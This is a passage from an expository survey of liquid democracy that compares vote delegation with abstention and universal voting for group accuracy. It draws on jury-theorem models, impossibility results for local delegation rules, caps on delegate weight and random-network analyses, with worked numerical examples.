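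Voters can also delegate too little because they worry about other people's motives. Malenko and Malenko (2025), in *Voting Choice*, analyse investment funds that let investors either vote on company decisions themselves or leave the vote to the fund's manager. If investors have different preferences, they may keep their votes too often, giving more weight to what they want than to what the manager knows. Having the choice can then leave investors worse off overall. When investors differ mainly in their information, having the choice generally benefits them, although managers who receive fewer votes may put less effort into research.

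### Voters who want their own vote to be right

All these results assume that truth-seekers care about whether the group is right. Bloembergen and colleagues instead assume that each voter wants the vote cast on their behalf to be accurate, and dislikes the effort of becoming informed. A voter who votes in person gets a payoff of *q* − *e*, where *q* is their competence and *e* their effort. A voter who delegates to somebody with the same interests spends no effort and gets a payoff equal to that person's competence. If two people delegate to each other, each gets 0.5, the accuracy of a coin toss.

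Suppose Ana has a competence of 0.8 but needs 0.25 in effort to use it, while Dee has a competence of 0.6 and needs 0.05.

| | Dee votes | Dee delegates to Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Ana votes | Ana 0.55, Dee 0.55 | Ana 0.55, Dee 0.80 |
| Ana delegates to Dee | Ana 0.60, Dee 0.55 | Ana 0.50, Dee 0.50 |

In both equilibria, one person votes and the other delegates. In the first, Ana votes, and both votes are right with probability 0.8. In the second, Ana delegates to Dee, and the probability is 0.6. Dee would like Ana to vote but can't make her do so by delegating too, because then neither of them votes.

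Larger groups can overdelegate for a different reason from the one Dhillon and colleagues describe. Bloembergen and colleagues prove that an equilibrium always exists when it is certain which voters want the same outcome. In the equilibrium they construct for a group where everyone has the same interests and can delegate to anyone, the member whose competence minus effort is highest votes, and everyone else delegates to that member. Suppose this is the expert in the previous section's committee of eleven, who is right with probability 0.7. Each ordinary member, who is right with probability 0.6, gets a more accurate vote and saves effort, but the committee's chance of being right falls from 0.774 to 0.700.

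Better coordination wouldn't solve this, since each member already has what they want. The outcome therefore depends largely on what members are trying to do when they delegate. A member who asks "Who knows more than I do?" will always delegate to Ana. To find the best number of delegations, the member would have to ask how many others have already delegated to her.

*Tracking Truth by Weighting Proxies in Liquid Democracy* (2021) keeps the self-interested voters but lets each of them divide a vote among several people, which makes it possible to find an arrangement that gives the group its best chance of being right. In the co-operative, each of the six ordinary members could give Ana a quarter of a vote and cast the other three quarters. Ana would then have 2.5 votes and the others 0.75 each, close to the ideal ratio of 3.42 to 1. The group would use all seven judgements and be right with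 probability 0.814, compared with 0.805 for the best plan with whole votes. But members who care only about their own accuracy would still give Ana their whole vote, so splitting votes helps only if somebody recommends the right fraction and the others accept it.

### Delegating one at a time

Much of the trouble comes from people choosing at the same time. In a 2021 model by Ben Armstrong and Kate Larson, members instead delegate one at a time and see every earlier delegation. According to Dhillon and colleagues, the members share a goal, know one another's competence and find voting a burden. The process ends when no further delegation would improve the group's chance of being right.

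The co-operative would stop after two delegations to Ana, because everyone could see that a third would lower its chances of deciding correctly. Members make only delegations that help, so the group is never less accurate than it would be under universal voting.

Organisations could copy part of this by displaying each delegate's current number of votes. But members would also have to know how competent everyone is, and people who delegated early might not look again. The best delegations can also be too hard to compute. *Liquid Democracy for Low-Cost Ensemble Pruning* (2024) reports that finding the delegations that maximise a group's accuracy is NP-hard, even approximately. This means no known method reliably finds a good plan for a large group in a reasonable time. The same paper notes that some simple delegation rules have still beaten direct voting in a wide range of computational tests.

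In their own tests, however, Armstrong and Larson used classifiers, programs that sort items into categories, in place of voters. In small groups they could work out the best delegations, but even these didn't significantly improve accuracy. In groups of a realistic size they had to use strategies that a computer could calculate quickly, and those made no significant difference either.

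## Could abstention achieve the same gain more simply?

A member who knows little about boilers can leave the decision to better-informed people by not voting. She doesn't have to work out who the expert is, and nobody has to keep track of delegations. In many groups abstention works about as well as delegation, and in some it works better, even though it can't give one person's judgement more weight than another's.

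### Why decline a free vote?

In the 1994 elections in Illinois, 3,106,566 people voted for governor but only 2,144,200 voted on an amendment to the state constitution. Nearly a million people who were already voting skipped the amendment, even though amendments came first on the ballot, so neither the trouble of getting to a polling station nor fatigue can explain the difference. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1996), in *The Swing Voter's Curse*, offered another explanation, that people who know little about a question can have good reason not to vote on it, even when voting takes no effort and they favour one side.

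Their argument starts from the fact that a vote matters only when it changes the result. Suppose Ben, Cai and Eli are voting on the boiler, each with a competence of 0.6, and Dee, whose competence is 0.55, is deciding whether to vote too. Her vote can change the result only if the others split two to one and she sides with the one, which produces a tie and a coin toss. In that case the other two are still right with probability 0.55, so following them would be slightly better than tossing a coin. Her vote therefore lowers the group's chance of being right from 0.648 to 0.630.

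The name "swing voter's curse" comes from the winner's curse in auctions. When companies bid for an oil lease, each estimates what the oil is worth, and the winner is likely to be a company that overestimated. A sensible bidder therefore considers what must be true if its bid wins and bids less, just as a sensible voter considers what must be true if her vote decides the result.

An uninformed voter can do better by abstaining than by voting for the option she thinks is better. In an example from Feddersen and Pesendorfer, voters choose between the status quo and an alternative that everyone would want if its cost were low and nobody would want if its cost were high. Most voters know only that the cost is high with probability 0.9, but at least one voter knows the cost. If all the uninformed voters chose the status quo, the only votes for the alternative would come from informed voters, who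 support it only when the cost is low. An uninformed vote could then change the result only when the status quo was the wrong choice. But if all the uninformed voters switched to the alternative, each of them would have reason to switch back. They can avoid this problem by abstaining, which leaves the decision to whoever knows the cost. Feddersen and Pesendorfer say that these voters "delegate their vote via abstention". In *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory*, subjects behaved much as the theory predicts.

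### When everyone knows something

In that example, people know either the answer or nothing beyond the initial odds. McMurray (2013), in *Aggregating Information by Voting*, studied electorates in which everyone has some information and competence varies continuously. Many people should still abstain. If *m* is the average competence of those who vote in a large electorate, a person is indifferent between voting and abstaining when their own competence *t* satisfies

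*t*/(1 − *t*) = √(*m*/(1 − *m*)).

Taking logarithms turns the square root into a factor of one half, so people should vote if their ideal weight, as described earlier, is at least half that of a voter with average competence. When competence is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the cut-off is 0.71 and 59% of people vote. In another of McMurray's examples, nobody's competence exceeds 0.51, the cut-off is about 0.503, and 56% vote.

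Someone with a competence of 0.75 should vote even when thousands of people know more. Her vote matters only if the others have split almost evenly, which means that an unusually large number of well-informed people have made a mistake.

McMurray proves that the pattern of voting and abstention most likely to lead the electorate to the right answer is an equilibrium. Pressing everyone to vote would add weak judgements at full weight, and discouraging everyone of below-average competence would lose useful ones. Abstention is still a crude way to weight votes, because each judgement counts either fully or not at all. It also requires people to know roughly how competent they are, and overconfident people will vote too often.

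### Strengthening everyone who still votes

Abstention strengthens everyone who still votes, while delegation strengthens only the people whom the delegators choose. If Ben and Dee abstain in the co-operative, Ana has one vote in five instead of one in seven, but so do Cai, Eli, Fay and Gus. If Ben and Dee delegate to Ana, she has three votes in seven and the others still have one each.

This matters in the committee of one expert with a competence of 0.7 and four other members at 0.6. The expert should have about twice as many votes as each other member, and abstention can't produce that ratio. In the table, the same people abstain regardless of which option they favour, and a coin toss breaks ties.

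| Who votes | Probability that the committee is right |
|---|---|
| All five | 0.717 |
| The expert and three others | 0.684 |
| The expert and two others | 0.696 |
| The expert and one other | 0.650 |
| The expert alone | 0.700 |
| The four others without the expert | 0.648 |

Every pattern of abstention does worse than universal voting, whereas one delegation to the expert raises the probability to 0.720.

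Abstention does badly here because the four ordinary members are equally competent, so the group can't use it to remove its worst judgements. It does better when competence varies more. In the earlier group of four informed members and one who knew nothing, delegation raised the probability of being right from 0.770 to 0.821. Dhillon and colleagues point out that, without delegation, the best plan is for the uninformed member and the weakest of the other four to abstain. That raises the probability to 0.807, so abstention achieves nearly three-quarters of the gain from delegation.

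Delegation can also do harm where abstention would not. *Vote Delegation with Unknown Preferences* (2021) describes two members who can either abstain or delegate at random among three equally competent voters. If both delegate to the same voter, which happens one time in three, that voter has three of the five votes and decides alone. If each voter has a 0.6 chance of being right, this reduces the group's chance of being right from 0.648 to 0.600. Otherwise, any two of the three voters have a majority, as they would if the other two members had abstained. Delegation therefore gives the group an average chance of 0.632, compared with 0.648 under abstention.

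### What delegation guarantees

Mooers and colleagues compare a rule that lets members vote or delegate to an expert, whom the system chooses at random, with one that lets them vote or abstain. Their model covers a group of any finite size whose members all want the correct outcome. The two options are equally likely to be correct, everyone's errors are independent, and nobody communicates before voting. The group has at least one expert, and all experts have the same publicly known competence. It also has at least two ordinary members, who know only their own competence, which can fall anywhere between 0.5 and the experts' level.

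The comparison covers equilibria in which all ordinary members follow the same strategy, all experts follow the same strategy, and nobody's decision to vote depends on which option they favour. In these equilibria, experts always vote, and ordinary members vote only if their competence is above some threshold.

According to the theorem in the paper's June 2026 version, at least one equilibrium with delegation gives the group a strictly better chance of being right than universal voting. This holds for any group size, any number of experts and any continuous spread of competence over that range. Abstention has no such guarantee, because in some groups universal voting beats every equilibrium in which members sometimes abstain. The best equilibrium with delegation beats the best one with abstention in some groups and does worse in others.

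McLennan's argument from the previous section implies that the strategy that gives the group its best chance is an equilibrium. Showing that universal voting is not an equilibrium is therefore sufficient to prove the result for delegation.

Suppose everyone else votes and Dee's competence is barely above 0.5. In a group of odd size, her choice matters only if the others are tied. If she votes, she breaks the tie correctly about half the time. If she delegates, she copies an expert, who is right more than half the time even when the others are tied, because experts are more likely than ordinary members to be on the correct side. Dee therefore does better by delegating, so universal voting can't be the group's best strategy, and the best strategy must include some delegation. A similar argument covers groups of even size.

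In a group of five with one expert at 0.7 and ordinary members who average 0.6, the expert is right in 61% of the ties that Dee could break. If everyone else were certain to vote, Dee should therefore delegate whenever her competence was below 0.61. But the other ordinary members face the same choice, and some of them will delegate too. If their competence is spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.7, accounting for this lowers the threshold to 0.543, so a member who ignores it will delegate far too often.

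The proof doesn't work for abstention in groups of odd size. If the others are tied and Dee abstains, a coin toss decides, and her own judgement is at least as good as a coin toss. She therefore has no reason to abstain, so everyone voting is an equilibrium and may be the best one. In groups of even size, Dee's vote matters only when it turns a one-vote win into a tie, as it did with Ben, Cai and Eli. If she knows almost nothing, she will abstain, and the guarantee then holds for abstention too.

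The guarantee for delegation requires some chance, however small, that a member knows almost nothing. Otherwise every ordinary member could be accurate enough that even one delegation does harm. With a single expert whose accuracy is 0.7, that happens when ordinary members' accuracy is above 0.604. Mooers and colleagues think it more natural to allow for a few nearly uninformed voters than to rule them out, which seems reasonable for most real groups.

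Delegation's guaranteed improvement over universal voting can be too small to matter. The proof that abstention has no such guarantee uses a group of three, with one expert and two ordinary members whose competence is usually close to the expert's. Suppose the expert is right with probability 0.7 and the probability density of an ordinary member's competence *q* is proportional to (*q* − 0.5)², so that ordinary members average 0.65. Universal voting is then right with probability 0.741. In the only equilibrium with any abstention, the expert decides alone and is right with probability 0.700. Delegation beats universal voting by only about 0.0003.

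### How much does either rule add?

Mooers and colleagues calculated predictions for two groups they later used in experiments. Experts have a competence of 0.7, and ordinary members' competence is spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.7. The delegation and abstention figures are for the best equilibrium of the kind described above.

| | Five members, one expert | Fifteen members, three experts |
|---|---|---|
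| Chance of being right under universal voting | 0.717 | 0.832 |
| Chance with delegation | 0.731 | 0.843 |
| Chance with abstention | 0.724 | 0.849 |
| Share of ordinary members who delegate | about 22% | about 16% |
| Share of ordinary members who abstain | 40% | 40% |

Delegation does slightly better in the smaller group and abstention in the larger one. With competence spread this way and only one expert, abstention already does better in a group of nine, 0.770 to 0.768. With three experts, abstention does better at every size tested, from 5 to 45 members. When most ordinary members are nearly as competent as the experts, delegation does better in the smaller groups, but its gain over universal voting is less than 0.1%.

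Members should abstain more often than they delegate because delegating has a larger effect on the count. If Dee abstains, her side loses one vote, but if she delegates to an expert who disagrees with her, the other side also gains one. Delegating should therefore require more doubt about her own judgement than abstaining does.

McMurray's rule for large electorates also gives almost exactly the right rate of abstention for the group of fifteen. Those who vote have an average competence of about 0.66. A member whose judgement is worth half as much is half as far above chance, at about 0.58. Forty per cent of ordinary members fall below that level and would abstain.

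The predictions assume that members choose the right threshold. If all twelve ordinary members of the larger group abstained, each expert would have one vote and the group would be right with probability 0.784. If all twelve delegated, one expert would hold a majority of the votes about a fifth of the time, and the probability would fall to 0.767. Mooers and colleagues find that in this group, the range of thresholds that improves on universal voting is half as wide for delegation as for abstention. The largest possible loss from delegation is more than six times the largest possible gain. This matters because the subjects in their experiments delegated far more often than predicted.

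In most of the numerical examples, the best equilibrium under either rule raises the chance of a correct decision by 1% to 3%. A much larger gain requires a much better expert. With one expert who is right with probability 0.9 and four ordinary members whose probabilities are between 0.5 and 0.7, both rules improve on universal voting by 14%, and they differ by less than 0.01%.

Dhillon and colleagues find that the best equilibrium of liquid democracy is at least as good as the best one under voting with abstention. This does not contradict the results above, because their model lets members abstain as well as delegate, while Mooers and colleagues allow only one or the other in order to compare them.

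### Different aims, costly information and shared errors

In the model, everyone wants the same thing, information is free and errors are independent. Delegation might look better without those assumptions, so Mooers and colleagues relax them one at a time in a group of three, with one expert and two equally competent ordinary members.

Suppose everyone knows what the expert wants, and each ordinary member is equally likely to want the same or the opposite. Whether the rules allow delegation or abstention, there can be an equilibrium in which members who share the expert's aims leave the decision to her and the others vote. For example, suppose the expert's competence is 0.8, Cai and Dee each have competence 0.6, and only Cai shares her aims. If Cai delegates, the expert has two of the three votes, so Cai gets the outcome he wants with probability 0.8 and Dee with probability 0.2. If Cai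 abstains, the expert and Dee have one vote each, so Cai's probability falls to 0.6 and Dee's rises by the same amount, to 0.4. Before ordinary members know whether they will agree with the expert, each has a 0.564 probability of getting what they want under both rules.

Other competence levels give different rankings. With the expert at 0.7 and the others at 0.6, the equilibrium with abstention no longer exists, and delegation is slightly better than everyone voting (0.551 versus 0.550). With the expert at 0.8 and the others at 0.7, everyone voting is better (0.600 versus 0.593).

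In the version with costly information, ordinary members can pay to become as well informed as the expert. Delegating lets them benefit from the expert's accuracy without paying, but the group then has less information in total than it would with abstention. In some examples, the losses from the additional mistakes exceed what the members save.

In the last version, the two ordinary members can make the same error. With some known probability, their judgements are identical, as they might be if both had read the salesman's brochure, while the expert's judgement remains independent. The best equilibrium is then the same under both rules, with the same chance of a correct decision.

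## Does delegation help or harm accuracy in a large electorate?

In committees of five or fifteen, the best amount of delegation usually raises the chance of a correct decision by a percentage point or two. The potential gain is often smaller in a large electorate because universal voting is already so accurate there, and delegation can reduce accuracy by far more than it can in a small committee.

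Suppose 10,000 voters have a competence of 0.6 each, and each knows only one other voter, an expert whose competence is 0.7. The network of who knows whom is then a star with the expert at the centre. If everyone votes, about 6,000 of the 10,001 votes will be correct, give or take a hundred, so a wrong majority is practically impossible, as the jury theorem predicts. If all 10,000 delegate to the expert, the electorate is right only when she is, so it gets about three decisions in ten wrong, even though every delegator chose someone more competent than themselves.

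Fewer than 10,000 delegations can do the same harm. When the expert is wrong, the correct option can still win if enough of the people who kept their votes support it. If a share *f* of the electorate delegates to her, the others cast about 0.6 × (1 − *f*) of all votes for the correct option, which is more than half as long as *f* is below one sixth. A thousand delegations therefore do no noticeable harm, while 2,500 do as much harm as 10,000. The limit is lower when the vote is closer. If the ordinary voters had a competence of 0.51, and there were enough of them for universal voting to be reliable, it would be about 2%.

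### Rules that use only local information

The voters could avoid this mistake if they knew the shape of the network. In *Liquid Democracy: An Algorithmic Perspective* (2021, first presented in 2018), Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia asked whether any delegation rule is safe without that knowledge.

In the model, each voter knows some of the others and delegates only to an acquaintance who is more competent by at least a fixed margin, α. This assumption favors liquid democracy because every delegation passes the vote to someone more competent, so nobody delegates to someone who only seems competent, and cycles can't form.

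A delegation rule is local if a voter's decision depends only on who their acquaintances are and which of them are better by the margin. For example, "delegate to a random acquaintance who is better than you" is local, but "delegate only to someone who won't delegate further" isn't, because it depends on what the other person does.

Kahng and colleagues set two requirements. Both concern the gain, the amount by which delegation changes the electorate's chance of being right.

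- **Positive gain:** for some fixed amount γ above zero, and for every sufficiently large number of voters, at least one network of that size has a gain of γ or more.
- **Do no harm:** for every ε above zero, however small, there is a size beyond which the gain is at least −ε on every network.

Positive gain is very easy to satisfy. For example, an electorate could be made up of pairs in which one member has a competence of 0.7, the other has 0.3, and the weaker member knows the stronger. If everyone votes directly, the result is no better than a coin toss. If every weaker member delegates, the remaining voters all have a competence of 0.7 and two votes each, and a large electorate is almost certain to be right. Do no harm is much harder to satisfy because it applies to every network, although it allows losses in small groups.

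If everyone who knows a better voter delegates, the star network violates the do-no-harm requirement. Kahng and colleagues prove that no local rule meets both requirements, even a more cautious one that tells people to delegate only when they know several better voters.

The proof starts from the fact that a rule can have positive gain only if voters sometimes delegate under it. Suppose that under such a rule, a voter with five acquaintances, two of them more competent, delegates to one of those two half the time. The proof constructs an electorate with 20,000 voters in this position, each with a competence of 0.6. They all know the same two experts, who each have a competence of 0.7, and each also knows three other ordinary voters. A further 80,000 voters know nobody and are right half the time.

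Under universal voting, about 52,000 of the 100,002 votes are correct, a safe majority in an electorate of this size. Under the rule, about 10,000 people delegate, roughly 5,000 to each expert, and everyone else casts about 46,000 correct votes. If either expert is right, the correct option gets about 51,000 votes or more and wins. If both are wrong, which has probability 0.3² = 0.09, it loses. Delegation therefore lowers the electorate's chance of being right from nearly 1 to 0.91, and the chance stays at 0.91 if the whole example is scaled up.

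A rule that recommends delegation less often can still reduce accuracy, because the same construction works with a closer vote and more people. Letting voters rank their more competent acquaintances doesn't help either, because the experts in the construction are equally competent. With *k* experts, the loss that the proof guarantees approaches the probability that all *k* are wrong. For five experts who are each right with probability 0.7, that is only about 0.002, although the loss could be larger in other networks.

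Whether one more delegation is dangerous depends on how many others are about to choose the same delegate and how close the vote would otherwise be. A voter in this position cannot see either, even if they know the delegate well.

### Limiting how many votes one person can hold

A central system can track both how many people have chosen each delegate and who else is available. Kahng and colleagues describe an algorithm, Greedy Cap, that finds the voter whom the most others would accept as a delegate and gives that voter delegations up to a fixed limit. It then removes everyone involved from consideration and repeats the process with the remaining voters, so no vote is delegated more than once.

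They prove that this algorithm has positive gain and does no harm if the limit keeps rising as the electorate grows, but more slowly than the square root of the logarithm of the number of voters. That square root is about 3.7 for a million voters and 4.8 for ten billion. The theorem is about growth rates and doesn't set a particular limit, but any limit that rises this slowly stays small even in very large electorates.

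The proof divides elections by how close they would be if everyone voted directly. If direct voting would almost certainly produce the wrong decision, delegation can do almost no harm. If it would almost certainly produce the correct one by a comfortable margin, the limit on delegation prevents a small group of those casting votes from overturning the majority. Close elections are harder to analyze. If many people delegate, average competence rises enough for the correct side to win, and if only a few do, the chance of a correct decision hardly changes.

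The theorem also requires everyone's competence to be some distance from 0 and 1. Otherwise the voters who are always right and those who are always wrong could nearly cancel out, leaving the decision to two people with competences of 1/3 and 2/3. If only one of them needs to be right, the electorate decides correctly with probability 7/9 when everyone votes directly. If the weaker one delegates to the stronger, the probability falls to 2/3, however large the electorate is. Real voters are rarely certain to be right or wrong, so the requirement seems mild.

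The central coordination is a larger concession, because voters no longer decide independently whether to delegate and to whom, and the system has to know which voters are better informed than others. A platform could impose a simple limit without that knowledge, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

### When the less competent delegate is the better choice

Caragiannis and Micha (2019), in *A Contribution to the Critique of Liquid Democracy*, find larger losses when they compare local rules with whichever of two simple policies would have done better: everyone votes, or everyone who can delegate does. They prove that any local rule can fall short of the better policy by nearly one half if the margin α is small.

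For example, suppose 100 followers each vote correctly with probability 0.5, and the one expert they know does so with probability 0.55. All other voters are isolated, and their votes are certain. Under some local rule, each follower delegates to the expert with probability 0.6.

In one version of this electorate, the correct option needs 35 more votes from the followers and the expert. If everyone votes directly, it gets them with probability above 0.999. Under the rule, only about 40 followers vote directly, and they would almost never supply 35 correct votes without the expert, so the probability falls to 0.55. In another version, the correct option needs all 101 votes from the followers and the expert. Full delegation succeeds with probability 0.55, but the rule almost never succeeds, because the 40 or so followers who vote directly would all have to be right as well. The followers can't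 tell which version they are in, because the two differ only in people they don't know.

These examples depend on votes that are certain, and the second also depends on a majority of one. They are good evidence against a guarantee that covers every network, but they are little help in estimating how often delegation harms accuracy.

Caragiannis and Micha also question the assumption that people should delegate only to somebody more competent. Suppose 50 of 101 voters are always wrong. The other 51 form a star whose centre has a competence of 0.98 and whose other members have 0.99. Without delegation, all 51 must be right for the majority to be correct, which has probability 0.98 × 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.59. If the 50 better voters delegate to the slightly worse one at the centre, only that voter has to be right, and the probability rises to 0.98.

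In their other, less extreme example, a committee has five members, one of whom is certain to be right but is unknown to the rest. Jo has a competence of 0.7, Kim 0.6, and Ivo and Lee 0.5 each. Kim can delegate to Jo or Ivo, and Lee can delegate to Jo.

| Delegations | Probability that the committee is right |
|---|---|
| None | 0.795 |
| Kim to Ivo | 0.675 |
| Kim to Jo | 0.775 |
| Lee to Jo | 0.790 |
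| Kim and Lee, both to Jo | 0.700 |
| Kim to Ivo and Lee to Jo | 0.850 |

In the best arrangement, Kim delegates to someone less competent than herself. Jo and Ivo then have two votes each, and because the fifth member is always right, the committee decides correctly if either Jo or Ivo is right. If Kim makes the same choice while Lee votes directly, the result is the worst in the table. Whether a delegation helps can therefore depend on whether someone else delegates.

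Caragiannis and Micha prove that calculating the best achievable accuracy to within 1/16 is NP-hard, even for a planner who knows the whole network and everyone's competence. Their proof uses a network in which one voter is always right and everyone else tosses a coin. If two people each hold exactly half of the other votes, the electorate is right with probability 3/4, because the voter who is always right breaks the tie when those two disagree. Any other arrangement gives at most 11/16. Deciding whether the network allows such a split is as hard as solving a standard type of logic puzzle. Caragiannis and Micha therefore question whether voters acting independently would find the best arrangement when a planner can't.

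Butterworth and Booth (2023), in *A Contribution to the Defense of Liquid Democracy*, reply that voters only need to find an arrangement that works better than the system it replaces, not the best one. That seems right, and it makes the hardness result matter much less in practice.

They also think the harmful networks would appear only as small parts of a much larger one, where their effects would be negligible or cancel out. With a limit on weight, enough casting voters and average competence above one half, they argue, the jury theorem guarantees the correct outcome anyway. But under those conditions, the theorem also guarantees the correct outcome for universal voting. They make a good case that limited delegation is safe in a large electorate, but give no reason to expect it to be more accurate. Delegation could still save most people the effort of studying the question.

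The two papers also disagree about whether less competent voters would delegate to more competent ones. Caragiannis and Micha doubt that a voter with a competence of 0.1 would delegate to one with 0.7, because a person who is confident of the wrong answer will regard the better voter as misinformed. Butterworth and Booth answer that most people would set up their delegations before the question arose, based on trust and reputation. Their figure of about 90% is an extrapolation, not a measurement, but the argument is plausible for any platform with standing delegations.

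### If voters choose their delegates partly at random

The impossibility result concerns the worst possible network. Berinsky, Halpern and colleagues (2025) study typical cases instead in *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy*. Their article develops the 2021 paper by Halpern and colleagues, which also circulated as "In Defense of Liquid Democracy".

The model draws each voter's competence at random from the same distribution. One function gives the probability that a voter of a given competence delegates, and another gives the relative chance of choosing each possible delegate. Anyone may delegate to anyone.

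Delegation does no harm in this setting if two conditions hold with a probability that approaches 1 as the electorate grows:

1. The largest weight grows more slowly than the number of voters.
2. The average competence behind each vote rises by at least some fixed amount.

For the second condition, let *w* be a voter's weight and *p* their competence. The sum of *w* × *p* over all voters must exceed the sum of *p* by a fixed share of the number of voters. If nobody delegates, the two sums are equal.

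The first condition ensures that the casting voters' errors mostly cancel out. With *n* voters and a largest weight of *m*, the standard deviation of the number of correct votes is at most half the square root of *nm*. For a million voters and a largest weight of 1,000, that is about 15,800 votes, or 1.6% of the total. As the electorate grows, this percentage shrinks towards zero, but the improvement in average competence does not. In the star, one person holds every vote, so there are no other voters' errors to cancel out that person's.

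Berinsky and colleagues then prove that three models of delegation satisfy both conditions whenever competence varies continuously.

In the *upward* model, each voter delegates with the same probability, below 1, to a random voter who is more competent. The resulting weights can be modeled by adding voters one at a time, starting with the most competent. Each new voter either votes directly, starting a new group, or delegates to a random earlier voter and joins that voter's group. The chance of joining a particular group is therefore proportional to its size, which makes this an infinite Pólya urn process. Large groups grow faster, but new ones keep forming, so the largest group's share of the votes shrinks toward zero as the electorate grows.

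The theorem about the limit is less reassuring when almost everyone delegates, because the most competent voter's share of the votes then shrinks slowly as the electorate grows. A formula in the proof gives that voter's average weight. In an electorate of a million, it is about 1,100 votes if half of the voters delegate, but about 261,000, or 26% of the total, if nine in ten do. At that higher rate of delegation, the share would still be 13% in an electorate of a billion.

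In the *confidence-based* model, less competent voters are more likely to delegate, but they choose their delegates at random. Random delegation can help because those who vote directly are, on average, more competent than the electorate as a whole. Suppose half the voters have a competence of 0.5 and delegate with probability 0.6, while the other half have a competence of 0.7 and delegate with probability 0.2. Those who vote directly then have an average competence of 0.633, compared with 0.6 for all voters. Apart from the few votes lost in cycles, each delegated vote ends up with a random member of this more competent group.

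Weights stay small here because each voter directly receives only 0.4 delegations on average. Those delegators bring another 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 votes from people who delegated to them, the next step brings 0.064, and so on. The average casting voter therefore holds 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + … ≈ 1.67 votes. This is a branching process, like a family in which each person has fewer than one child on average. Some groups of linked delegations grow large, but nearly all stop growing quickly. With high probability, even the largest group's size is at most a constant times the logarithm of the number of voters. Because the groups are small, few voters end up in cycles.

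The *general continuous* model gives every voter the same chance of delegating and makes more competent people somewhat more likely to receive delegations. The best voters can attract several each, so the families of delegators differ in size from the start. But because only a fixed fraction of people delegate, each generation is smaller than the last when averaged over the electorate, and the largest weight again grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of voters. This model is the most realistic of the three and fits the delegation behaviour in experiments by Berinsky and colleagues.

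These results don't contradict the impossibility theorem. In the star, everyone has heard of the same person and nobody else. In the random models, only competence makes a voter better known, and its effect is gradual. The results therefore apply best to groups in which people spread their trust widely and choose delegates independently.

### If universal voting is already right

Showing that delegation does no harm in a large electorate is very different from showing that it improves accuracy. Mooers and colleagues object that, in the limit of an infinitely large electorate, delegation can strictly improve accuracy only if some voters are less than 50% likely to choose correctly.

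If average competence stays above one half by a fixed amount, universal voting becomes almost certain to be right as the electorate grows, so delegation can't improve accuracy in the limit. Berinsky and colleagues therefore prove positive gain for cases in which the average is below one half before delegation and above it afterwards. An average below one half means that some voters are more likely to be wrong than right, which can happen, for example, when a misleading advertisement has fooled people who would otherwise have guessed. But delegation produces no gain in the limit in the more familiar case, where some people know a lot and others know little.

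Delegation can still improve accuracy in an electorate of realistic size. Suppose 101 informed voters each have a 0.6 probability of voting correctly, and another 1,010 voters toss coins. If everyone votes directly, the coin-tossers can by chance favor the wrong side by enough to outweigh the informed majority, and the electorate is right with probability 0.73. If ten coin-tossers delegate to each informed voter, that probability rises to 0.98. With a hundred times as many voters of each kind, the electorate would almost certainly be right even without delegation.

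The objection is correct about the limit, but delegation can still bring useful gains in accuracy when the informed voters' lead is small compared with the noise from everyone else. The coin-tossers in this example could do just as well by abstaining, because their delegations give every informed voter the same weight.

### Several delegates or a divided vote

A cap limits how many delegations one delegate can receive. In *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy*, Gölz, Kahng and colleagues propose asking voters to name more than one acceptable delegate, so that the system can choose among them and keep the largest number of votes held by any delegate as low as possible. If Dee would be equally happy with Ana or Ben, her vote can go to whichever of them has fewer votes.

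"The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy" studies a model in which people who already hold votes tend to attract more. Letting voters name several possible delegates instead of one reduces the largest number of votes any one person is expected to hold, and Kahng and colleagues describe the gap as doubly exponential. To illustrate that scale, taking the natural logarithm of a million twice gives 2.6. Simulations with realistic numbers of voters also showed a large reduction. The model has no correct outcome, so it measures how evenly votes are spread, not whether the electorate decides well. In a star network, ordinary voters are connected only to the central voter, so they cannot name several delegates.

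If voters can split their votes, as in the earlier example of the co-operative, a planner can give the group its highest possible accuracy on any connected network, as Zhang and Grossi prove in *Tracking Truth by Weighting Proxies in Liquid Democracy*. When everyone knows everyone, the planner calculates the ideal weights and scales them to add up to the number of voters. Anyone whose scaled weight is below 1 keeps that much of their vote and gives the rest to people whose scaled weights are above 1.

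In a group with two experts who are each right with probability 0.9 and three members who are each right with probability 0.6, the ideal weights are 1.96 votes for each expert and 0.36 for each of the others. Each of the three weaker members therefore keeps 0.36 of a vote and gives 0.32 to each expert. In the star at the start of this section, the same calculation has each of the 10,000 ordinary voters giving the expert about one nine-thousandth of a vote. Splitting helps there mainly because it lets ordinary voters keep almost all of their own vote.

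Zhang and Grossi also simulated voters who decide for themselves and tend towards better delegates without always choosing the best one. Under some conditions, their divided votes made the group more accurate than simple majority voting. Voters who sometimes miss the best delegate spread their votes more widely, which keeps the group from relying on one person.

### Networks with famous people in them

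Real acquaintance networks are less uniform than the random models, in which anyone can choose anyone, and less lopsided than the star. *Liquid democracy under vote correlation* (Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues, 2026) builds on a 2025 paper by Chatterjee and colleagues about the types of network on which local delegation can work. These include networks where everyone knows the same number of randomly chosen people and networks where nobody has more than a fixed number of connections. Chatterjee and colleagues stress that delegation changes both the average quality of the votes and how far the total can stray from that average.

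Limits on how many people know each voter can keep any one voter from collecting too many votes, even without a central cap. Suppose competence ranges from 0.5 to 0.9, people delegate only to someone they know whose competence is at least 0.1 higher, and no more than five people know any one voter. A chain of delegation then has at most four steps, so the voter at its end can hold at most 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781 votes, however large the electorate is.

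A single celebrity whom everyone knows breaks this bound. A voter can also become a celebrity during the vote, as popularity attracts more delegations. Li and Pournaras simulated groups of 150 voters who arrived one at a time and could pass votes on. When newcomers could see earlier delegations and strongly favoured popular delegates, nearly all the votes ended up with one person. When the delegations were hidden, the votes were spread across the equivalent of about ten equally powerful delegates, though the largest held around 24%.

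This differs from the Pólya urn in the upward model, where a group twice as large is only twice as likely to attract the next delegation. If that chance grows faster than the group's size, one early leader can end up with almost all the delegations. Li and Pournaras had no data for setting the strength of this herding, so their simulations show what could happen but not how likely it is. They do identify an assumption that the reassuring theorems need, that voters don't copy one another's delegations.

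### News that arrives after people delegate

So far, the casting voters' errors have been independent. Gilbert and colleagues drop that assumption by adding a public event between delegation and voting, such as an audit, an announcement or a piece of misinformation. The event has two possible versions, and a voter's competence can depend on which one occurs. The votes are independent given the version that occurs, but not overall, because the same news can mislead many people at once.

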